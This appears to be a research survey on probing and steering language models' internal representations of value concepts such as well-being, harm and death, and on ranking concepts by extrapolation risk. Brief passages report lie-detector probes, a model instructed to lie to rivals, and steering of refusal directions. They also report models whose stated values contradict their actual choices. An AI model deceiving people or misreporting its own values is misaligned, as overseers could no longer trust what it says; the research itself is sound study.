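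Training probes on cases that separate the features seems to help a good deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes where truth conflicted with both likelihood and obedience to instructions. Some earlier probes failed, apparently because they had tracked those features. These failures also appeared in the larger and newer Gemma 4 31B, so capability alone doesn't remove the problem. A new probe, trained on examples where instructions conflicted with the truth, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

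### Cosine similarity depends on scale

If the life-evaluation and positive-emotion probes both work, the next step is to compare their directions. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine near 0 does not prove that the model represents the criteria separately.

But the cosine depends on the units of the activations. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives a cosine of 0. Now suppose the model stores its first activation at a third of the size, and the next layer multiplies it by 3 before using it. The model's answers don't change. But to produce the same scores as before, the probes need weights (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. If the model shrinks the second activation instead, the cosine is −0.8.

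*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) states the general rule that if an invertible matrix M changes the activations from h to Mh, changing the probe from w to M⁻ᵀw keeps its scores the same. (An invertible change is one that can be undone, and M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse.) However, the angles between probes generally change.

One remedy is to correlate the two probes' scores over the balanced set of lives. This uses the formula for the agreement between two judges, treating the probes as the judges and replacing S with the covariances of the activations. The correlation is the same in any units but depends on the lives, so researchers should use the same set for every model they compare.

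### When criteria can be recovered at all

Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies whether hidden variables could be recovered from unlimited data. For a broad class of models, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives conditions under which two models that produce exactly the same output probabilities must have activations that differ only by an invertible linear change. Under these conditions, if a linear probe can find life evaluation in one model, a linear probe can also find it in the other.

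This doesn't single out the human criteria, though. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) explains that researchers can't remove the remaining linear ambiguity because they don't observe the hidden variables directly. A model could store life evaluation and positive emotion, or their sum and difference. Each pair can be calculated from the other, and both support the same verdicts. Researchers need labelled lives to tell which combination corresponds to what people call positive emotion.

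The data also have to be varied enough. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations can identify hidden concepts without assumptions about their type. Even when the data as a whole are not diverse enough, local comparisons can identify some of these concepts. If two criteria never separate in any class, comparison cannot distinguish them. This applies to the model's training text as well as to the researcher's lives. For example, a model trained before anyone had restarted a heart might not have learned to represent heartbeat and brain function separately.

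### Moral foundations, emotion and well-being

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed a small model, OLMo-2 1B, for six areas of moral concern: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on very small test sets.

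The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26. Six probes built the same way for unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore seem distinct but share something. That might be emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't run a control for that.

The size of the cosine varied with the method. When six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having its own, their average cosine was 0.53, twice the moral figure. Calculating the moral directions from differences between average activations, instead of from probe weights, raised their cosine from 0.22 to 0.41. If one study's cosine for well-being differs from another's for personhood, the difference might therefore be due only to their methods.

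Unlike probes, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of criteria in advance. It is a network that learns a very large set of features and rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of them at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly to work out what it represents. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. The features they found related to care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, which could be two criteria of harm.

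Sparse autoencoders have been less successful for measurement. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) concludes that probes built on their features offer no advantage in ordinary probing. These probes also generalised poorly to new kinds of data, and discarding features that looked irrelevant helped only modestly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model represents a question as answerable. The best single features were right about 80% of the time on familiar data, compared with 90% for linear probes, and results on unfamiliar data were mixed. It may be best to use sparse autoencoders to suggest criteria and then test those criteria with balanced sets.

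Positive emotion is probably easy to find in current models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that they extracted directions for 171 emotions, that these directions differed mainly in how pleasant and intense the emotion is, and that the directions influenced the model's behaviour.

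However, a probe can find emotions even in a very simple model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same kind of analysis on static word vectors, which reflect the words each word tends to appear with but ignore the sentence it is in. The average of the vectors for all the words in a story was enough to recognise which of twelve emotions a character felt, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, even though the writer was told never to name the emotion. This is possible because stories about grief, for example, share vocabulary even without the word "grief".

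A probe for well-being should at least beat a word-vector baseline, because a life-evaluation probe could do fairly well from words like "promotion" and "proud". Language models did better than word vectors on several of Barenholtz's tests, and evidence that a direction changes behaviour should be considered separately.

A probe's label can also be broader than what its training data covers. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a probe for "wellbeing", built by instructing a model to write in a sad or a happy tone. In one small model the two sets of texts were more than three standard deviations apart, but they were written to differ in emotion, and nothing in the contrast varies how people evaluate their lives. It is therefore unclear how the probe would score Aino.

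### Removing a direction

To learn whether a model uses a criterion in its verdicts, researchers have to change the activations. If u is a probe's direction scaled to length 1, they can replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u

where u · h is the amount of h that lies along u. The probe can then no longer distinguish any cases, because every life has the same score. If the verdicts change much more than they do when researchers remove a random direction, the model was probably using something along u.

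If the verdicts don't change, the model may not use the criterion, or it may also encode the criterion in directions the probe missed. Researchers can remove more directions until no linear probe succeeds, but this may damage unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes, in a single step, everything a linear probe could use. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, the effect on predictions was concentrated in layer 11, although probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the layer where the model uses the information.

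Removal needs a balanced set as much as probing does. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example in which certain verbs appear mostly in the singular and others mostly in the plural. Even after a researcher correctly removes grammatical number, the verb's identity still predicts it, so removing every trace of number would mean removing the verb's identity too. Similarly, in ordinary lives, positive emotion would still predict life evaluation after a researcher had removed the correct direction for life evaluation. Removing positive emotion as well would show nothing about either criterion separately.

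Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Jayabahu steered a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals. When the true bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers ranged only from 37% to 52% under steering with the direction that best revealed the truth. It ranged from 16% to 93% with the direction from the misleading probe, which was trained only on allies. So the direction that best predicts a criterion may influence the verdict less than another direction does.

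*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used steering to separate a concept from the behaviour that usually accompanies it. Chatbots mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent harm or merely refusal. Zhao and colleagues added cases in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by harmfulness, while activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, grouped mainly by refusal.

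They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. If a direction only represented refusal, adding it should keep the answer at "No". The refusal direction did roughly this with harmless requests, whereas the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly". This is good evidence that the models use the two directions differently. The low cosine between them, about 0.1 in one model, is weaker evidence, partly because the directions come from different positions in the text.

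### Comparing the model with people

Researchers can compare the results of the removal test with the weight each criterion carries in human judgments of vignettes. They ask the model to rate the same four kinds of life from 1 to 7, before and after removing each direction, and calculate each criterion's main effect each time. All the figures in this table are invented, and the human ones come from the well-being experiment described earlier.

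| Ratings | Effect of life evaluation | Effect of positive emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Model | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Model without the life-evaluation direction | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model without the positive-emotion direction | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Removing each direction nearly eliminates the effect of its own criterion and doesn't change the effect of the other, so this model represents the two criteria separately and uses both. But it gives life evaluation six times the weight of positive emotion, while people give it only a third more. Even 100% probe accuracy for both criteria would not show whether the model separates them, uses them, or weights them as people do.

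Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used a similar design but studied different kinds of value rather than the criteria of one concept. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. People's average ratings for morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

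Qwen's grammar ratings depended on both grammar and morality, while its moral ratings hardly depended on grammar and had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Its activations showed the same pattern. At one layer, the morality and grammar scores had a correlation of 0.75, and the grammar scores depended on both qualities, while the morality scores depended only on morality. Because the ratings and the activations agree, the result is unlikely to be just an accident of how Cho and colleagues built their directions.

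They report that suppressing the morality direction repaired the model's confusion between morality and grammar, which suggests that the model had been using that direction to judge grammar. They suppressed the direction by reversing it, because removing it had not given reliable results in their checks. Reversal is a stronger intervention that gives the model activations representing the opposite moral judgment, so it is less clear what the model would do with no moral information. The confusion appeared mainly in open-weight models, but some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, confused morality with the price of objects in the background.

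Other comparisons with people use how concepts relate to each other instead of weights. Moral psychologists put care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of these groups in the six directions, and care was most often paired with sanctity. But there are only ten ways to divide six concepts into two groups of three, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. Even a clear match would show only that the model relates the concepts to each other as people do, not that it applies any of them to split cases as people do.

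The human data also needs care, because average weights can hide two groups who judge differently. If each person uses only one criterion, a model that weights the criteria equally could match their average and still disagree with every one of them about Aino.

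## Can the measures rank concepts before deployment?

A developer whose system applies fifty value concepts may only have time to run careful experiments on ten. To choose those ten well, the developer needs a rough estimate of each concept's extrapolation risk:

extrapolation risk = number of new cases the system will judge × share of its verdicts people would reject × average harm of a rejected verdict

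Disagreement, probes and judgments of split cases help only with the middle factor. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have ranked value concepts by this risk, let alone tested such a ranking, so the evidence comes from related problems.

### A candidate score

A simple score multiplies three estimates:

score = V × P × H

V is the share of people who would reject even the most popular verdict on a split case. P is the chance that split cases become common while the system is in use. H is the harm if split cases become common and the system judges them badly.

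V comes from people's verdicts. If two random people disagree about a case with probability *d*, the smaller camp's share is

V = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

If disagreement is 42%, V is 0.30, so at least 30% of people will reject the system's verdict whatever it is. Even a correlation as high as the 0.98 between two models of well-being can't replace V, because it describes people's lives, not their judgments.

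All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Concept | V | P | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Harm | 0.10 | 0.90 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Personhood | 0.40 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.0 |

Personhood comes last with a P of 0.05, but with a P of 0.10 its score would be 4.0 and it would come first. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth. If the developer knows only that P lies between 0.01 and 0.25, with each doubling in that range equally likely, personhood comes first 37% of the time and last 59% of the time.

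V also varies less than the other two inputs. It can't exceed 0.5, while P and H could easily differ by a factor of a thousand between concepts. Suppose a typical concept's V is within a factor of 2 of the middle value, and its P and H are each within a factor of 6. The correlation between the logarithms of V and the score would then be about 0.26. Measuring V carefully would hardly change the ranking, except among concepts with similar P and H.

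The developer has some control over P. A system that summarises medical notes judges the lives its patients already have, whereas one that redesigns a city to raise life evaluation might produce many satisfied but joyless people. Otherwise, P depends largely on which causal links new technology will break, and we can't learn that from past data.

The score also misses errors that everyone would recognise. For instance, V would be close to zero if an AI police officer arrested heart transplant surgeons for murder. Disagreement among models might reveal some of these errors, since it helped Zhang and colleagues find requests on which models broke their specification. It seems best to report this disagreement next to the score, since multiplying it into the score would hide it whenever V is small.

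### Testing a ranking

To test whether V predicts rejected verdicts, researchers could estimate V for each concept and publish the ranking before training models on ordinary cases only. A separate team would then write new split cases, and new participants would say which of the models' verdicts they reject. If the measure works, concepts with a higher V should have higher rejection rates.

Some of that match would be guaranteed, because V is the lowest rejection rate any system could achieve on the cases used to estimate it, so the withheld cases should be of a different kind. Researchers might estimate V for well-being from lives shaped by jobs and illness, then test the models on lives shaped by brain implants. They should also check whether the ranking is more accurate than one from a simpler method, such as asking a few engineers to guess the order. P and H need separate tests, since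 researchers can't learn which technologies will arrive by training a model.

The natural statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of concepts. With ten concepts, ρ must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about thirty concepts, each with its own list of criteria and its own experiments.

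Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues ran a similar test on easier material in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025). They trained classifiers to detect offensive tweets from one American city, had a second model predict which tweets from other cities the classifiers would get wrong, and ranked the cities by predicted accuracy. The best predictor, Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the ranking by actual accuracy. But its average correlation was −0.015 for 15 categories of Amazon reviews, where the best of the other predictors reached only 0.392.

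Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how close the true accuracies were. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across cities and 1.5 across product categories, so small errors in the estimates could reorder the categories. A study of value concepts could therefore get a high correlation just by including the football goal alongside happiness. That wouldn't show that its measure could rank happiness, dignity and fairness correctly, which is what a developer would need.

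The closest study in subject matter is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). They took 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each model's support for the other values changed. They then tried to predict these side effects from information available before training.

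Predictions based on the similarity of two values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects. Predictions based on the model's activations as it responded in line with each value or against it reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could have done better than about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

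In another experiment, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained 64 models on sets of six values each. Models whose values had more similar activations were better at returning to those values after the researchers inserted a response that violated them (a correlation of 0.43). Both results concern how separate values affect each other, so they don't rank concepts by extrapolation risk. But they suggest that measurements taken before training can be informative if they use behaviour instead of definitions, which is a reason to doubt that ratings of abstract words would be much of a shortcut. Researchers could try the same method on the criteria of a single concept.

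### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Agreement between models has successfully predicted accuracy in a simpler setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of image classifiers. Earlier research had found that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images often predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, such as foggy photographs, through the equation

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*

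where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Finding *a* and *b* this way requires labels for the shifted images. Baek and colleagues discovered that the rate at which two neural networks agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

On one new set of test photographs, the agreement line has *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. It predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs will get 88.6% on the new ones. The line fitted to the networks' real accuracies gives 87.9%.

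The full method was typically accurate to within about 2 percentage points when the pattern held. It was off by about 5 points on images of cancer tissue and on wildlife photographs, where the pattern failed. Users can detect such failures without labels, because the agreement rates don't form a clear line in those cases either. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) showed that it can easily fail for models fine-tuned from a single large pretrained model. Copies that differed only in the order of their training data agreed too often on shifted data, which makes accuracy look higher than it is. On one set of corrupted images, the accuracy estimates had an average relative error of 37% for these copies, compared with 15% for copies whose final layers started from different random values.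 Using separately pretrained models also worked on language tasks.

Label quality also matters. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy can reverse if some training labels are wrong, a misleading cue correlates with the labels, and the network fits even the wrong labels. Data about value concepts could easily have both wrong labels and misleading cues.

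Measuring accuracy also requires assuming that each case has a right answer. If 60% of people call Aino happy and 40% don't, a method like this could at most predict how often a model will give the majority's answer.

### Value rankings and later behaviour

Researchers have also ranked the values of individual models and checked whether the rankings predict behaviour. A researcher who signs an Alignment Forum post as Tim did this with Zhang and colleagues' conflict scenarios. The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength θ and estimates

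probability that value A beats value B = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" has a strength of −3.41, so craft should win 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap between the two is only 1.73, so craft should win 85% of the time.

On scenarios left out of the fitting, the rankings correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. The results of a small test of longer conversations mostly agreed with the rankings, though Tim had deliberately chosen pairs with large predicted differences. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse.

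*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tested a more distant prediction by comparing how strongly 28 models favoured each of 16 values in dilemmas with their scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models resist harmful requests. Six of the values correlated significantly with those scores, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.55 in absolute value. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation among the 16. But many of the models come from the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent data points.

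The same paper also reports how two models answered when asked directly which values mattered more to them. These answers correlated negatively with the models' choices in the dilemmas, at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, although their choices put it first. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices describe later actions much better than stated preferences do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between reported values and choices in both humans and models.

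Even preferences inferred from choices may not predict behaviour on a different task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred how seven models ranked a set of outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the models' held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better work.

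In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of this. Models' value profiles carried over fairly well from ratings to choices between conflicting values, but less well to text the models wrote freely. A developer who ranks concepts using vignettes should check at least a few of those concepts on the task the system will actually do.

### Would a survey in 1900 have flagged death?

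Another test of the measures is to take a concept whose criteria technology has already separated and look for judgments from before the change. Death is the obvious choice. *Defining Death Anew* explains that mechanical ventilation let the heart and lungs keep working after the brain had failed. Transplant surgery then created a need for ethical and legal clarity about when a patient is dead, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*.

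The surveys about death seem to start too late to test whether the measures work in advance. For *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*, Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues (2021) searched for surveys about death and organ donation and included 45. The earliest paper they examined appeared in 1972, after ventilators had come into use. In most of the surveys that asked, about 75% of respondents accepted brain death as the death of the person. In one Ohio survey, 86.2% of respondents classified a brain-dead patient as dead, 57.2% said the same of a patient in a coma, and 34% said so of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Vignettes can clearly reveal that the concept is fragile, but these vignettes came after doctors had already encountered the problem.

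Court records go back further. When a married couple died in the same accident, the inheritance could depend on who died first, so judges sometimes had to decide whether someone with a destroyed brain was still alive. In *Vaegemast v. Hess*, a Minnesota case from 1938, the court upheld a finding that a wife had outlived her husband by "an appreciable time", although her injuries had removed nearly all of her cerebrum.

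A more striking example is the Kentucky case *Gray v. Sawyer* (1952), in which a witness had seen blood spurting from a decapitated woman. Several doctors testified that she had briefly survived her husband, while the court remarked that, realistically, a decapitated person is dead. The doctors and the court were disagreeing about a real split case before most hospitals had ventilators. The case is poor data, though, because there are few like it and each side had money at stake.

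Doctors also knew that death wasn't a single event. Time's *What Is Death*, an old report on tests of an electrocuted convict, says the chief difficulty is that different parts of the body die at different times. So a researcher in 1900 could probably have written a vignette about a machine that keeps the heart beating after the brain is destroyed, and might have found a high V. But few people would have thought such a machine likely to exist soon, so P would have been tiny and the candidate score could have ranked death near the bottom.

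Kentucky later adopted separate tests. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Determination of death* (2006), doctors check whether unassisted breathing and circulation have irreversibly stopped. If machines maintain breathing and circulation, doctors check whether all brain function has irreversibly stopped. Read literally, this settles the hospital cases but still counts the decapitated woman as alive until her heart stops.

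The criteria for motherhood separated in a similar way. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother, and an old legal maxim held that the mother is always certain. Since the 1980s, a gestational surrogate has been able to carry an embryo made from another woman's egg. Adoption had already made people used to separating birth from raising a child, but they had no practice separating birth from genes.

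Legal systems then disagreed about who counts as the mother. English law treats the woman who carries the child as its mother. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California instead sided with a genetic mother against a surrogate, because the genetic mother had intended to raise the child. A vignette could have described such a case in 1950, but it is unclear whether anyone collected people's judgments about one at the time.

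We also pick death and motherhood as examples because we know they split. A fair test would include concepts that could have split but didn't, and nobody can score those now without knowing the outcome. Researchers could avoid this by collecting judgments about many concepts today, predicting which will split, and checking the predictions in twenty years.

### Objections to ranking

A ranking can only account for criteria that someone has listed. To estimate how many are missing, two teams could make lists independently. Suppose one team lists eight criteria, the other lists six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's criteria. If it also found half of all the criteria, the total is twelve. The two lists together contain ten, so two are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because teams with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.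 Classifiers trained to disagree might help find some of the missing criteria.

People may also change their minds once a technology becomes familiar, which would make today's V a poor guide. Nobody seems to have tracked judgments of death from before ventilators to after, but familiarity hasn't produced a consensus. Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, showed 1,386 Americans a short educational video before asking about a brain-dead patient. While 81.1% correctly said the patient was legally dead, 41.9% thought the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected brain death. Some of them may only have wanted to respect the family's wishes. An official effort to revise the American model law paused in 2023 because the participants couldn't agree. A developer should still repeat the measurements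 as a technology spreads.

A low V or a low spread among models could also reflect shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

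Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can rise on shifted data when predictions are consistently wrong. These results are a good reason to estimate V from people, although people can all be mistaken too. If they never change their minds, they won't reject the system's verdict, so extrapolation risk as defined here doesn't count the error.

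Referring uncertain cases to people would help, but developers would still need to rank concepts. A system first has to detect that a case is unusual, and a classifier that was trained to judge happiness from ordinary lives and follows only the ladder may be confident that Aino is happy. The choice of people also matters, because one person's answer can't settle a question that divides everyone else. And a system that makes a million judgments a day, 2% of them about split cases, would refer 20,000 cases a day to people. Its developer would have to decide which concepts deserve their attention, which requires some kind of ranking.

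### Choosing what to examine and certifying as safe

How good a ranking has to be depends on its use. Suppose a score's rank correlation with true extrapolation risk is 0.45, which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues reached on their own prediction task. If the two are jointly normal on some scale, the ten highest-scoring concepts out of fifty would include about four of the ten riskiest, compared with two for ten concepts chosen at random. That improvement would help a developer decide what to examine first, and a concept wrongly placed near the top would only lead to an unnecessary experiment.

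The same score would put two or three of the ten riskiest concepts in the bottom half. A developer who certified the bottom half as safe would release those concepts unexamined. A ranking also only orders the concepts, so even the lowest-scoring one might be too dangerous to use. To certify a concept, the developer would need to estimate directly how often people reject the system's verdicts on it, using cases like those the system will handle.
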